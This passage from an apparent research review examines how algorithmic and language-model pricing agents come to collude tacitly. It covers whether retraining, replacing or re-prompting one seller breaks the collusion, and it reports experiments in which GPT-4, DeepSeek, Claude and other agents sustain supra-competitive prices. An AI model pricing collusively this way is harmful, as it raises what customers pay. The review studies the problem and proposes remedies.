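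According to den Boer and colleagues, Abada and Lambin likewise suggest that too little exploration is one cause of what they call "seemingly collusive outcomes". They also doubt that a one-period price cut can reveal a punishment scheme. In later work with Tchakarov, they report that more sophisticated algorithms defected to competitive prices instead of colluding more robustly.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, who conducted the 2020 study, replied to Asker and co-authors in *Algorithmic Collusion*, attributing the different results to how the programs explore. Their sellers explored at random, whereas those of Asker and co-authors explored mechanically. A common form of mechanical exploration starts every estimate far too high, so whenever the program tries a price, the result falls short of the estimate and the program moves on to the next price. They maintain that programs with asynchronous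 updating do learn genuinely collusive strategies when exploration is random.

One of their own tests in the 2020 study fits this distinction. When they set all the starting values high and turned off random choice, the sellers colluded almost perfectly. A very high price is therefore not evidence that collusion is genuine.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso say the reply relies on the same evidence as before, namely the response to forced price cuts and the fall in prices when sellers become less patient. They call the deterrence incomplete because it is real against a one-period price cut but only apparent against the best plan. They suggest that the pairs are in a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player's beliefs are correct about everything it sees but may be wrong about what would follow a move it never makes. Random exploration doesn't remove the problem if it ends before the partner's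 strategy has settled. In that case, a retrained agent can learn something its predecessor couldn't, because it explores against a partner that has stopped changing.

### Gaining from a partner without lowering prices

A retrained agent that finds a better response will leave the old convention, but customers may gain little. In the example with prices of 1.62 and 1.89, customer surplus is 0.49 per potential customer, compared with 0.44 when both sellers charge 1.78 and 0.72 at competitive prices. Customers therefore get about a sixth of the possible gain. The partner serves 22% of potential customers instead of 42%, and its profit falls by 40%.

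Some of the gains that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found may depend on pushing the partner's price up. If both sellers usually charge 1.78 and the partner never goes higher, the agent can earn at most 0.353 per period, about 10% more than before. In other pairs, undercutting alone can bring more than 10%, for example when the agent used to charge more than its partner, so the average gain of 17.5% doesn't show how often agents raise their partner's price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report the profits that follow a best response, but not the market prices.

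Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023) do give such prices in *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*. They trained pairs of Q-learners by three published methods, then froze one seller and replaced the other with a program they call the attacker. The attacker changes its price and records how the frozen seller responds, always moving toward the nearest combination of prices it hasn't tried. It then searches these records for the repeating sequence of prices with the highest average profit and follows the shortest route to it. For the seller trained by Calvano and colleagues' method, recording the responses took at most 1,562 periods, or about five and a half days at one price change every five minutes. The original training takes hundreds of thousands of periods.

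The attacker maximised either its own profit, which Rocher and colleagues call adversarial competition, or the average of both sellers' profits, which they call adversarial collusion. The table gives the frozen seller's profit first and its partner's or the attacker's second. Costs are zero and prices run from 0 to 1.

| Training method of the frozen seller | How customers choose | Pair trained together | Attacker maximises its own profit | Attacker maximises both profits |
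|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesauro and Kephart | All buy from the cheaper seller | 0.002 and 0.003 | 0.000 and 0.600 | 0.300 and 0.300 |
| Klein | All buy from the cheaper seller, and fewer buy at higher prices | 0.091 and 0.091 | 0.000 and 0.243 | 0.091 and 0.091 |
| Calvano and colleagues | Logit demand | 0.278 and 0.233 | 0.229 and 0.363 | 0.255 and 0.255 |

In the last row, the attacker earned at least 30% more than either seller had earned in the original pair. This independently supports the view that trained Q-learners can be exploited. The test is not a close replication, though, because it used a different price menu and capped training at a million periods, and the original pair was only mildly collusive, with a profit gain of about 28% on the standard scale.

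The result for Klein's method shows most clearly that a better response need not help customers. Rocher and colleagues translate it into a market with prices between €0 and €25. After the attack, the frozen seller charges €18 and sells nothing, while the attacker charges €12 and serves everyone who still buys. A monopolist in that market would charge €12.50. The original pair earned as much as if both sellers had charged a steady price of about €6. On that basis, retraining one seller for its own profit would have doubled the price customers paid.

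With logit demand, Rocher and colleagues use hotel rooms that cost €50 and sell for €50 to €100. The attacker ends up charging €82 on average and the frozen seller €91. The paper compares these prices with a market in which both sellers charge €50, but doesn't give the prices the pair charged when trained together. Profits allow a rough comparison with that pair. The sellers' combined profit rose from 0.511 before the attack to 0.592 after it, so customers probably paid more. The outcome might look better for customers if the sellers had started out strongly collusive. In the standard market, similar margins would mean prices of about 1.64 and 1.82, which customers would slightly prefer to 1.78 from both sellers.

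Rocher and colleagues present adversarial collusion as a way for one firm to raise its rival's profit along with its own. An owner whose profit collapses will soon change or switch off its program, so an attacker that wants the arrangement to last has a reason to share. In the market of Tesauro and Kephart, where two sellers trained together had ended up with close to zero profit, the attacker raised both sellers' profit to 0.300. In the other two markets, it only matched the original pair's average profit. A retrained agent can therefore start or restore collusion without cooperation from its rival's owner. In a test with three sellers, two of them frozen after training by the method of Calvano and colleagues, adversarial collusion gave each seller a profit of about 0.14, somewhat above the 0.12 that competitive prices would give under the formula.

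The attacker needs an estimate of its rival's profit, which it gets by treating the two firms as symmetric. If it earned 0.20 when it charged 0.5 and the rival charged 0.6, it estimates that the rival would earn 0.20 with the prices reversed. The estimate would be harder to make for real firms with different costs or products.

Rocher and colleagues also let the frozen seller's owner respond. In each round, the seller retrained fully against the attacker, which then mapped the new strategy and attacked again. In Tesauro and Kephart's market, the attacker earned high profits for three rounds, after which the high prices disappeared and both sellers earned nothing. The decline was less complete in the other markets. Klein's seller recovered only part of its profit each time, and both sellers' profits tended to fall over ten rounds. The seller trained by the method of Calvano and colleagues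 also recovered after each attack, but the attacker kept finding new ways to exploit it. Repeatedly retraining both sellers reduced the profits of collusion more than a single best response by one of them.

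## Simulations in which one partner is replaced and learning goes on

In a real market, the incumbent may keep learning while the reformed agent settles in, so the incumbent's strategy changes as well as its prices. No published simulation seems to test this directly by clearing one seller's table and letting its old partner keep learning. The closest experiments match each trained seller with one from a different pair, which replaces the incumbent's partner with a program trained elsewhere.

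### New partners with learning on

Calvano and colleagues wanted to know whether a program that had learned to collude with one partner in simulation could also collude with a different one on the market. They re-paired the converged sellers from their main experiment, turned off random exploration but left the learning rule on. The average profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then rose again. The new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the time the original pairs needed, at a profit gain somewhat below the original. When they switched exploration back on, the profit gain returned to its original level.

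Without random exploration, a seller changes its price only when its estimate for the current price falls below its estimate for another. Suppose that in one situation the seller's table gives a price of 1.78 a value of 6.40 and the next-best price a value of 6.28. The new partner charges 1.47, so the seller earns only 0.16, and the best value in the next row is 6.00. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the estimate for 1.78 falls to 0.85 × 6.40 + 0.15 × (0.16 + 5.70), or 6.32. After a second visit with the same result it falls to 6.25, and the seller switches to the other price. Both sellers make many such corrections, stopping when their choices earn roughly what their tables predict. A seller never retries a price whose estimate is too low, which may be why the new pairs fall a little short of the old ones.

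The quick recovery is weak evidence that the earlier training helped. The original pairs could not settle until their random exploration had faded, which takes about a million periods on Calvano and colleagues' schedule. The re-paired sellers did not explore, so they did not face this delay. A fair comparison would need untrained sellers that also learn without exploring.

### The same test with learning off

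Eschenbaum and colleagues trained pairs of sellers with 20 possible prices, at several levels of production cost, and then matched sellers from different training sessions. The average profit gain in training was between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the cost. With learning turned off, the re-paired sellers earned the competitive profit on average, even when the market ran for longer. When the sellers kept learning, collusion also broke down at first but eventually returned to a fairly high level.

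Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched frozen sellers at random 2,000 times and averaged the long-run price over all 225 starting points. The collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and 7.4% of the matchings ended below the competitive price. If both sellers charged one steady price, an index of 0.134 would mean a profit gain of about 0.22, close to the low point in the test by Calvano and colleagues. The index was about the same, 0.138, when the matched sellers came from pairs that had settled on the same price. Settling on the same price is apparently not enough, because the sellers also need compatible replies in every situation on the way to that price.

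| Test | Learning after re-pairing | Before | Soon after | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | on, no exploration | profit gain 0.85 | about 0.20 | somewhat below 0.85 |
| Eschenbaum and colleagues | off | profit gain 0.70 to 0.87 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Eschenbaum and colleagues | on, no exploration | profit gain 0.70 to 0.87 | low, but above 0 | fairly high |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | off | collusion index 0.67 | not reported | 0.13 |

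Replacing one seller therefore breaks the convention, at least among these Q-learners, but prices stay low only if the Q-tables can no longer change. If learning continues, the two sellers build a new convention, because both pursue their own profit in the same market and with the same learning rule as before.

Eschenbaum and colleagues found an exception when they trained sellers that saw only their own last price, not their rival's. For some cost levels, these sellers kept their high prices with new partners, even with learning off. A simpler rule is less able to adapt to one particular rival. They conclude that regulators should worry less about programs that learn to collude on their own and more about firms that coordinate on how to design them. If two firms did so, replacing one program with another of the same design might not lower prices.

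A reform may also replace a seller with a fixed rule rather than another trained program. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched each of their 2,048 frozen sellers with nine scripted opponents. Against an opponent that always charged the competitive price, the average index was 0.12. This must refer to the trained seller's own price, since the index against an opponent fixed at the monopoly price was only 0.22. An index of 0.12 is a price of about 1.53, compared with 1.78 in the old pair, so the frozen incumbent cut its price most of the way to the competitive level. That is a larger cut than the result of Grondin and colleagues suggests, in which the other seller cut its price too little to keep its customers. The two tests differ in scale (2,048 sellers against 80 runs) and in the exact fixed price, and the incumbent did not learn in either.

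### Adapting to a stranger within a few months

Calvano and colleagues gave their re-paired sellers as long as they needed. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, asked what happens if the sellers have only 3,000 or 10,000 rounds, about one or three months at one price change every 15 minutes. They also let the owners choose how to prepare their programs, whereas earlier tests gave both sellers the same settings.

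Luo and colleagues first trained 500 pairs of Q-learners and sorted the 1,000 strategies by how much each earned with its own partner and against a best-responding opponent. "Colluding" strategies did well with the partner and badly against the best response. "Robust colluding" strategies did well against both, and "less colluding" ones earned little with their partners. Each agent's owner could choose one of these groups and a learning rate of 0.5, 0.05 or 0.005, or start from a random Q-table with a rate of 0.5. Luo and colleagues then simulated all the match-ups between agents that had not trained together and looked for pairs of choices where neither owner would want to switch.

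With equal costs, Luo and colleagues found a collusive equilibrium in which both owners choose a colluding strategy with the fastest learning rate, and the sellers reach a profit gain of about 70% after 10,000 rounds. In another equilibrium, the owners mix between fast-learning colluding strategies and robust ones, and the sellers reach about 50%. Three months were therefore enough to rebuild much of the collusion. Sellers that had trained together could exceed 80% with little or no adaptation, and the researchers suggest that this difference might help investigators spot programs that their owners had coordinated beforehand.

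Luo and colleagues found less collusion at 3,000 rounds, where owners did better with robust strategies that needed little further learning. Collusion also fell when both sellers had lower costs, which make undercutting more attractive. It did not persist when one seller's cost was 1.0 and the other's 0.8, because the lower-cost seller did better by competing. Calvano and colleagues had found substantial collusion with even larger cost differences, but their sellers learned together from the start with identical settings.

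The starting values in the tables also affected collusion. Luo and colleagues rescaled each table so that its highest value matched either collusive or competitive profits. In the standard market, a steady monopoly profit is worth 6.75 and a steady competitive profit 4.46. A seller whose table starts at 6.75 earns less than predicted from competitive play, so it keeps trying other prices. A seller whose table starts at 4.46 earns what the table predicts and hardly updates. Intermediate values were enough to lower collusion. When owners could choose their starting values, Luo and colleagues found two equilibria, a cooperative one in which both owners choose the high values and a less collusive one in which they mix between robust strategies with the intermediate values. An authority that supervises a retraining could use low starting values to make the reformed seller less likely to return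 to a high price.

The option with a random table comes closest to a seller whose memory the owner has wiped. Two such sellers reached about 65% against each other, but Luo and colleagues describe them as easy for most pretrained strategies to exploit. Even so, averaged over all possible opponents, the random table earned a profit gain of 35%, only modestly below the best option's 41%, and it did better than three of the nine pretrained options. But it never met a partner it had colluded with before, so this does not test resetting one seller in an established pair.

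All these replacements were Q-learners. When Keppo and colleagues paired a converged Q-learner with a language model, the pairs did not sustain high prices, whether or not the Q-learner kept learning.

### Partners that keep changing

If replacing an agent once lowers prices for a while, replacing agents repeatedly might keep them low for longer. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) tested a version of this in the standard market in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*. Four agents learned for 8,000 rounds. In one arm, each agent kept the same partner throughout. In the other, the agents were randomly re-paired after every episode, about every 50 rounds. The researchers preregistered their main hypothesis and analysis, which is unusual in this literature. A small Q-table set each agent's price, and an attached small language model had almost no influence on it.

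Keeping the same partner raised the profit gain, averaged over training, by 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35). The effect was positive in all twenty paired runs, and it also appeared in plain Q-learners without a language model. Re-pairing with a probability of one in four at the end of each episode, or about once every 200 rounds, was enough to lower the price to the fully re-paired level.

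The effect fades, however, if the sellers can see each other's prices. After the 8,000 rounds, the difference between the two arms was 0.15 with visible prices, and the data are compatible with no difference. After a million rounds, it was 0.08 to 0.22 with visible prices, depending on the learner, and still 0.59 to 0.77 with hidden prices. So when sellers can see their rivals' prices, as online sellers usually can, changing partners mostly slows the rise in prices.

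The hidden-price arm also matters for the dispute over punishment. A seller that cannot see a price cut cannot punish it, yet permanent partners still ended up with higher prices than re-paired ones. Arslan and colleagues think the reason may be what Banchio and Mantegazza call spontaneous coupling. When one seller happens to try a high price, the other earns more at whatever price it is charging, and its estimate of that price's value rises. If the two keep meeting, their estimates can drift up together without any threat. Only about half of the predictions they derived from this account came out in the right direction, so it remains only a possible explanation. If it is right, a replacement partner would only need to stay for prices to rise again, without first learning a punishment scheme.

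Arslan and colleagues also froze the trained agents and swapped their partners. The profit gain of the agents with permanent partners fell by 0.18 on average. It fell by 0.33 where they could see rival prices and by only 0.02 where they could not, much as in the test by Eschenbaum and colleagues with sellers that saw only their own price. In a follow-up with plain Q-learners and complete strangers from other runs, sellers that had always changed partners lost 0.18 and sellers with a permanent partner lost 0.28, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the collapse after re-pairing, in this test and the other frozen tests, may therefore come from meeting an unfamiliar program rather than from losing a special understanding between two partners.

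A marketplace operator can sometimes decide which sellers meet, but a seller's owner cannot, and two petrol stations on the same road will keep meeting whatever anyone decides. Arslan and colleagues do not claim that re-pairing is an effective or cheap remedy.

Calvano and colleagues found that random entry and exit weakened collusion more than any other change they tried, but it is a milder disturbance. They let an extra seller come and go in a market with one permanent seller and in a market with two. Its stays were short compared with the time re-paired sellers need to adapt, so the sellers can hardly have rebuilt their convention at every entry. The sellers' tables had separate rows for periods when the extra seller was absent, so they could learn one way of pricing with it and another without it.

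The experiment is a poor model of retraining because the extra seller was the same firm each time, and the others learned with the interruptions from the beginning. It suggests that an unstable market hinders collusion as it forms, but not that a newcomer would end existing collusion.

### Taking retaliation out of the learning rule

In September 2026, Sivachandran and Paleja proposed CURB, which gives every agent a new learning rule meant to stop collusion from forming while learning continues. The comparisons in the main text are all between groups in which every seller uses the new rule and groups in which none does, so they do not show what one seller using it could achieve.

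CURB penalizes retaliation by subtracting λ times a total variation distance from a seller's profit in each period. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between how often the seller charges each price after a rival defects and how often it charges that price after the rival cooperates. If a seller always charges 1.78 after the rival cooperates and always charges 1.54 after it defects, the distance is 1, and with λ = 0.2 the seller loses 0.2 in every period out of a profit of about 0.32. If it charges the same price in both cases, it loses nothing. The program identifies defection by comparing the rival's price with the median of the rival's recent prices.

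The effect depended on the penalty's strength, λ. At 0.05 the sellers colluded about as much as without the penalty, and at 0.10 somewhat less. At 0.2 they priced almost competitively, provided they also received invented experiences of price cuts that went unanswered. With three sellers, 0.2 was only partly effective and 0.5 was needed. The method also reduced collusion among sellers that choose quantities and among sellers that use neural networks. Sivachandran and Paleja prove their result on punishment threats only for two sellers and for collusion that depends on such threats. The sellers in the hidden-price condition of the study by Arslan and colleagues would not be penalized, because they never respond to a rival's price.

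Nobody seems to have tried giving the new rule to only one seller. Its partner could then undercut it without being punished, and would have reason to do so. The partner would still respond as usual to the reformed seller's own price cuts, and those real losses would counteract the invented experiences. Prices would probably end up between the competitive and the collusive level, because a seller whose price does not react to its rival resembles the leader in the earlier example, whose rival settles at a slightly lower price.

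For comparison, Sivachandran and Paleja also tested a platform rule. They trained sellers in a market where the platform used price to decide which seller customers saw, then tested them in the ordinary market. The profit gain was 0.07, compared with 0.88 for sellers trained without the rule. A temporary rule can evidently have a lasting effect if it covers every seller during training. However, prices were unequal, at about 1.45 and 1.72, and these sellers had not colluded beforehand.

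### The direct experiment

The missing test would start from pairs that have already converged, so that there is a convention to break. Researchers would then clear one seller's table and restart its exploration, leaving its partner's table in place. They would run at least three versions of the test.

- The partner stays frozen. Here the reformed seller can often find something better than its old behaviour, as the best-response calculations in the previous section show.
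- The partner keeps learning but does not explore.
- The partner keeps learning and also tries a random price now and then, as a program in live use might.

For comparison, they would run one pair with both tables cleared and another in which a seller that had converged in a different pair replaces the reformed seller. They would record both prices in every period until both strategies settled again. In a variation, they would hold the reformed seller at the competitive price for some time and then let it learn to maximize profit, to see whether the partner's lower price lasts after the rule ends.

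In the second version, the partner would probably lose its old strategy long before the reset seller had learned anything from it. The reset seller chooses almost at random at first, while the partner updates a cell each time it uses that cell. After 20 updates at α = 0.15, the old value keeps a weight of only 4%. Against a seller that chooses at random from the 15 prices, the best price is about 1.58, so the partner would presumably drift from 1.78 towards that. This would remove the responses that make a frozen partner hard to reform. It would also leave the pair roughly where untrained sellers start, and untrained sellers went on to collude in the original simulations.

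### How long it takes, and who pays

While the reset seller chooses prices at random and its partner charges 1.58, the reset seller earns about 0.23 per period and the partner about 0.31, compared with about 0.32 each under the convention. The reset seller's owner therefore bears nearly the whole loss, while customer surplus rises from 0.44 to about 0.58 per potential customer, half of the possible gain. On the original exploration schedule, 37% of the reset seller's choices are still random after 250,000 periods, which is more than two years at one price change every five minutes, and no owner would volunteer to bear the loss for that long.

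An owner would more likely retrain the program in simulation before putting it on the market. But the owner has no copy of the rival's table to train against, so the new program will not have trained with the incumbent, and the re-pairing results apply. At a profit gain of 20%, each seller earns about 0.246 per period, 23% less than before, although only one owner changed its program. If both sellers charge the same steady price, that price is about 1.53 and customer surplus is 0.66, four-fifths of the way to the competitive level.

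The published curve of the recovery covers 40,000 periods, which is about four and a half months at one price change every five minutes and 14 months at one every 15 minutes. If the profit gain rose in a straight line from 20% to 80%, each seller would lose about an eighth of its profit over that time. Calvano and colleagues describe the rise as rapid, so the real loss may be smaller. They take the result as a sign that training in simulation "may not be completely useless" for collusion. Eschenbaum and colleagues, whose original pairs needed two million rounds on average, think re-learning in the market would take too long to be feasible. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that re-learning would lose sellers money on live sales.

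The disagreement is partly about which programs firms use. A seller with a learning rate of 0.5 adapts faster than one with 0.15, and Frick argues that if newer algorithms can quickly learn to collude in the market itself, firms have less need to train them in simulation. The period of low prices after a replacement would be brief for sellers using such algorithms, but far longer for a shop that changes its prices once a day, since 40,000 daily price changes take about 110 years.

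## Experiments with language-model agents

Sellers built on large language models skip most of the trial and error that makes Q-learners slow. A language model is trained on an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives, and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while it is in use. In a pricing experiment, a program sends the model a prompt every period with instructions, recent prices and profits, and usually notes the model wrote the period before. The model answers with a price and new notes.

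A frozen Q-table responds only to last period's two prices, so it can't distinguish a one-period price cut from a permanent reform. A language model that reads the last 100 periods can make that distinction, so an incumbent with fixed weights can still adjust to a reformed agent within one run. In game-theoretic terms, the incumbent follows a single conditional strategy with a long memory.

An owner can reform a language-model seller by changing its prompt, which leaves the model's weights alone. Fine-tuning trains the model further and changes its weights, so the new behaviour no longer depends on an instruction. The owner can also replace the model with another and send it the same prompt. After fine-tuning or replacement, the prompt may still contain the old prices and notes, so the new seller reads a record of the convention it is supposed to abandon.

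### Two sellers with the same model

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024, last revised August 2026) put two sellers run by OpenAI's GPT-4 into the standard market for 300 periods. Each seller was told its own cost, a price ceiling, both sellers' last 100 prices, and its own sales and profits. It was not told the demand formula or that its rival was a program, and the sellers could not exchange messages.

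The study varied only the prompt. Both versions told the seller to maximise long-run profit. The "profit prompt" added a reminder not to undermine profitability, and the "volume prompt" added that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times, and both led to prices above the competitive price of 1.47. With the volume prompt, the price averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, and the profit gain was about 0.55. The profit prompt led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly level.

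In February 2026 they repeated the profit-prompt runs with GPT-5.2, a much newer model. The average price was 1.79 and the profit gain about 0.43. Two sellers holding steady at 1.79 would have a profit gain of 0.89, so prices must have varied widely, either between the two sellers or between runs.

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues searched the sellers' written plans. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. Because a model's written reasons need not be its real ones, they also reset finished runs to an early period, replaced one seller's notes with a single sentence about avoiding price wars, and asked for the price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average, about a twelfth of the distance from the competitive to the monopoly price. A sentence recommending undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The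 notes were erased in both tests, so their removal can't explain why the price moved in opposite directions. Concern about price wars therefore does raise prices, though the measured effect is small.

The sellers' actual responses to each other's prices were also weak. Fish and colleagues estimated how a seller's price depended on both sellers' previous prices. When the rival's price was 0.10 lower, a seller with the profit prompt charged about 0.01 less in the next period, and a seller with the volume prompt only 0.002 less. Taken literally, the profit-prompt estimate means that a permanent cut from 1.80 to 1.66 would bring the rival down only to about 1.77 and raise the cutter's profit by about 7%. But the estimate comes from ordinary play. Fish and colleagues did not force a large cut, which might provoke a stronger response. If the weak responses are typical, these sellers keep prices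 high because they expect a price war that would hardly happen, and a reformed seller could undercut them at a profit.

### One seller that differs

Fish and colleagues also ran 21 markets in which one seller had the profit prompt and the other had the volume prompt. Both sellers still charged more than the competitive price. The profit-prompt seller charged more than its partner, but less than it did against another profit-prompt seller, and the volume-prompt seller earned more. If one seller had been switched to the volume prompt as a reform, its owner would have no reason to reverse the change, and the other seller would lower its price part of the way to the competitive level.

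Keppo and colleagues tested more kinds of differences between sellers in the same market. Their main sellers ran on an open model from DeepSeek, with ten runs per condition and up to 1,000 periods per run. When both sellers were patient, prices settled 22% above the competitive price. The gap fell to 10% when one seller was told to care only about current profit, and to 7% when one could not see its rival's prices. The table gives average prices for these and the other pairs. The competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92.

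| What differs in one of the two sellers | Kind of change | Price with two like sellers | Price with one changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values only current profit | prompt | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Cannot see its rival's prices | data in the prompt | 1.80 | 1.58 |
| Has 14 billion weights instead of 32 billion | model | 1.80 | 1.78 |
| Is a trained Q-learner, frozen | algorithm | 1.80 | 1.51 |
| Is a trained Q-learner, still learning | algorithm | 1.80 | 1.58 |
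| GPT-5-mini, values only current profit | prompt | 2.31 | 2.00 |
| GPT-5-mini, cannot see its rival's prices | data in the prompt | 2.31 | 2.09 |

The pairs with a Q-learner never settled, so Keppo and colleagues reported the lower of the two prices in the last period instead of an average. Those two rows therefore somewhat overstate the fall in price. None of the changes involved fine-tuning.

Two impatient sellers brought prices down to 1.47, but one impatient seller paired with a patient one lowered them only partway. In a typical mixed run, the patient seller charged 1.65 and the impatient one 1.60, close to the leader and follower prices of 1.64 and 1.545 worked out earlier. Under the demand formula, the impatient seller earns about 9% less than when both charged 1.80, and the patient one about 19% less. Customers get about half of the possible gain.

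When one seller lacked data, the burden fell the other way. Keppo and colleagues derive how the critical discount factor changes if the rival notices a price cut only with probability ρ. In the notation of the grim-trigger example it becomes

(D − M) / [(D − M) + ρ(M − N)].

With the earlier numbers, this is 0.39 if the rival always notices and 0.87 if it notices one cut in ten. A seller that can't see its rival's prices can't retaliate, so its partner is free to undercut it. In a typical run, the better-informed seller tested lower prices and settled at 1.55 while the other stayed at 1.60. The seller without data then earned about 24% less than under collusion, and its partner 15% less. An owner who volunteered to stop watching its rival would therefore bear most of the lost profit.

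The GPT-5-mini results are less encouraging. Changing one seller lowered the price by about a tenth, but customers still paid more than the monopoly price, which is what a perfect cartel would charge. Keppo and colleagues present these five-run checks as confirming their main results, and the effect is in the same direction.

In all of these tests the unusual seller was present from the first period, so there was no established convention to break. Luo and colleagues come closer to testing an established convention. Their language-model sellers began with a record of earlier games, and those with a more collusive record tended to keep colluding, or to resume it, even after a rival had exploited them. The owner of a reformed seller can erase that seller's record but not the incumbent's.

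### Larger markets and mixed models

In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, collusion weakens beyond three sellers, but a good deal less than they report. Three sellers charged 2.00, exactly the monopoly price for three. They report that adding sellers breaks up collusion, with prices 11% above the competitive level for four sellers and 3% for five, but they measured every market against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls to 1.33 for four sellers and about 1.31 for five, so prices were actually 23% and about 15% above it.

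Swapping models can raise prices as well as lower them. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) filled four-seller markets with the cheapest current models from four companies, gave them all the same prompt, and ran each combination 20 times for 200 periods per run. Markets of four Claude sellers had a profit gain of 79%, Gemini markets 72% and DeepSeek markets 24%. GPT markets had no profit gain because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers left.

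Mixing models did not lower collusion on average. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, while markets that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with one seller running each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Lee tested markets split evenly between two models, but none where one seller used a different model from the other three, so the experiment doesn't show how replacing a single seller's model would affect collusion.

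Gemini opened with the highest prices but earned the least of the three collusive models, because its rivals charged a few cents less and it responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five. A reformed seller could do very well against incumbents like that. Lee calculates that if three sellers keep charging the monopoly price of 2.05, a fourth that charges 1.50 raises its own profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and cuts each rival's to 0.08. Customers would get roughly a third of the gain they would get from full competition.

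### Telling sellers not to collude

Banning collusion in the prompt is the easiest reform, but the evidence on whether it works conflicts. Keppo and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, apparently both sellers in each pair, and the price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. At that price each seller earns about a tenth of the competitive profit, so no owner would willingly keep the instruction. Lee, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) found that a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion between sellers that choose quantities, whereas outside enforcement did.

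Milder changes to a prompt may have no effect. Fish and colleagues rewrote the volume prompt to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, which should weaken collusion. The average price only moved from 1.689 to 1.685, and the sellers' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. Keppo and colleagues got competitive prices from their DeepSeek sellers by setting the discount factor itself to zero. The wording of a prompt is therefore a poor guide to its effect, and an owner who changes it has to test the result in a market. Asking the model doesn't help either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them into collusion, it said it would not.

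### How many agents it takes to change a name

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied a simpler kind of convention than a seller's, in which agents only need to agree and face no conflict between cooperation and undercutting. Two agents drawn at random each pick a name, which is a letter of the alphabet. Each gains 100 points if the names match and loses 50 if they don't. An agent sees its last five encounters but doesn't know that it belongs to a larger group. On three of the four models tested, groups of 24 agents with ten names to choose from agreed on one name within about 15 rounds.

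Ashery and colleagues found that agents running on Meta's Llama-3.1-70B conform quickly. After a single encounter, an agent kept its name 99% of the time if it had matched its partner's, and switched to its partner's name 97% of the time if it had not. So if an operator cleared the memory of one agent in a settled group, the agent would almost certainly be using the group's name again by its second encounter. Clearing the memory is useless here unless something also holds the agent to its new behaviour.

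In the main test, Ashery and colleagues started from a group that had agreed on one of two names, so that every agent's memory contained only that name. They then introduced a committed minority of agents that always used the other name, and looked for the smallest share of committed agents that would convert the whole group.

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention varied widely between models. For Llama-3-70B it could be as small as 2%, or one agent in a group of 48. For the older Llama-2-70B it could be as large as 67%, a majority of 16 agents in a group of 24. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell within this range. Llama-3.1-70B groups abandoned one of the two names without any committed agents. Below the threshold, the other agents kept their established name and the committed agents kept failing to match it.

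Payoffs don't explain these differences. Both names carry the same gain of 100 and loss of 50, so the best-response argument puts the switching threshold at one half. A single committed agent in a group of 24 accounts for most of an incumbent's last five encounters only about once in 1,300 times. Where one agent was enough, the switch was mostly due to the models' own leaning towards its name.

This leaning emerges only in the group. Agents with an empty memory chose each of the two letters about equally often. After two failed encounters, however, a Llama-3.1 agent that had played M and then Q chose M 85% of the time, while one that had played Q and then M chose Q only 45% of the time. Small differences like this accumulate until the group favours one letter, which Ashery and colleagues call the strong convention. Replacing a strong convention always took a larger committed group than replacing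 a weak one. An operator therefore can't judge a single agent's chances of changing a convention by testing it alone, and would have to run the whole group.

The thresholds are rough. For three of the models, Ashery and colleagues counted only groups that switched within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might succeed given more time, as the evolutionary models predict. The Llama-3-70B agents also remembered only three encounters, which makes them easier to convert. The conventions were harmless letters, and the committed minority would presumably need to be larger if the old convention rewarded its members more than the new one, as collusion does.

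### One cooperative agent among others

In social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma, the reformed agent has to resist exploitation as well as pressure to conform. *SODE* (2026) describes a test designed for this, in which five language-model agents play repeated games in pairs. Some are instructed to keep cooperating and not to retaliate, and the others are not. Agents can't recognise partners from earlier matches, so a cooperator can't build a reputation with any particular partner. The researchers track the round in which each agent first defects. If that round came earlier and earlier for the instructed agents, they would be drifting back to defection. If they never defected while their partners did, they would be holding to the reform and getting lower payoffs as a result.

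Related experiments suggest that agents that keep cooperating will be worse off for it. *CoopEval* (2026) compared language models across four social dilemmas and let a population of them adapt, so that models with poor payoffs became less common. The more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, disappeared, and everyone's payoffs fell. A cooperative model can disappear this way without changing its behaviour, because it is replaced after earning less than its rivals, much as a seller's owner removes a rule that loses money.

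*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), a preliminary study, used the diner's dilemma, in which a group splits the bill equally and each member is tempted to order something expensive. The researchers gave every agent a strategy in words, and agents then copied others in pairwise comparisons. Defectors started as a quarter of the population and, when the prompt didn't state the cost of punishment, took over by the second iteration. A single agent retrained to cooperate would have little chance under the same rule, since the other three-quarters of the population couldn't resist the defectors. The models carried out their assigned strategies without error, so the takeover probably resulted more from the copying rule than from any judgement by the models.

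Once the prompt stated that punishment would be severe, defection lost its advantage and every agent adopted the same cooperative strategy. Punishment protects a good convention here, just as it is supposed to protect high prices among sellers. But the new prompt changed the payoffs that every agent read, which an operator who controls only one agent cannot do.

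## Laboratory markets with people, and data from real markets

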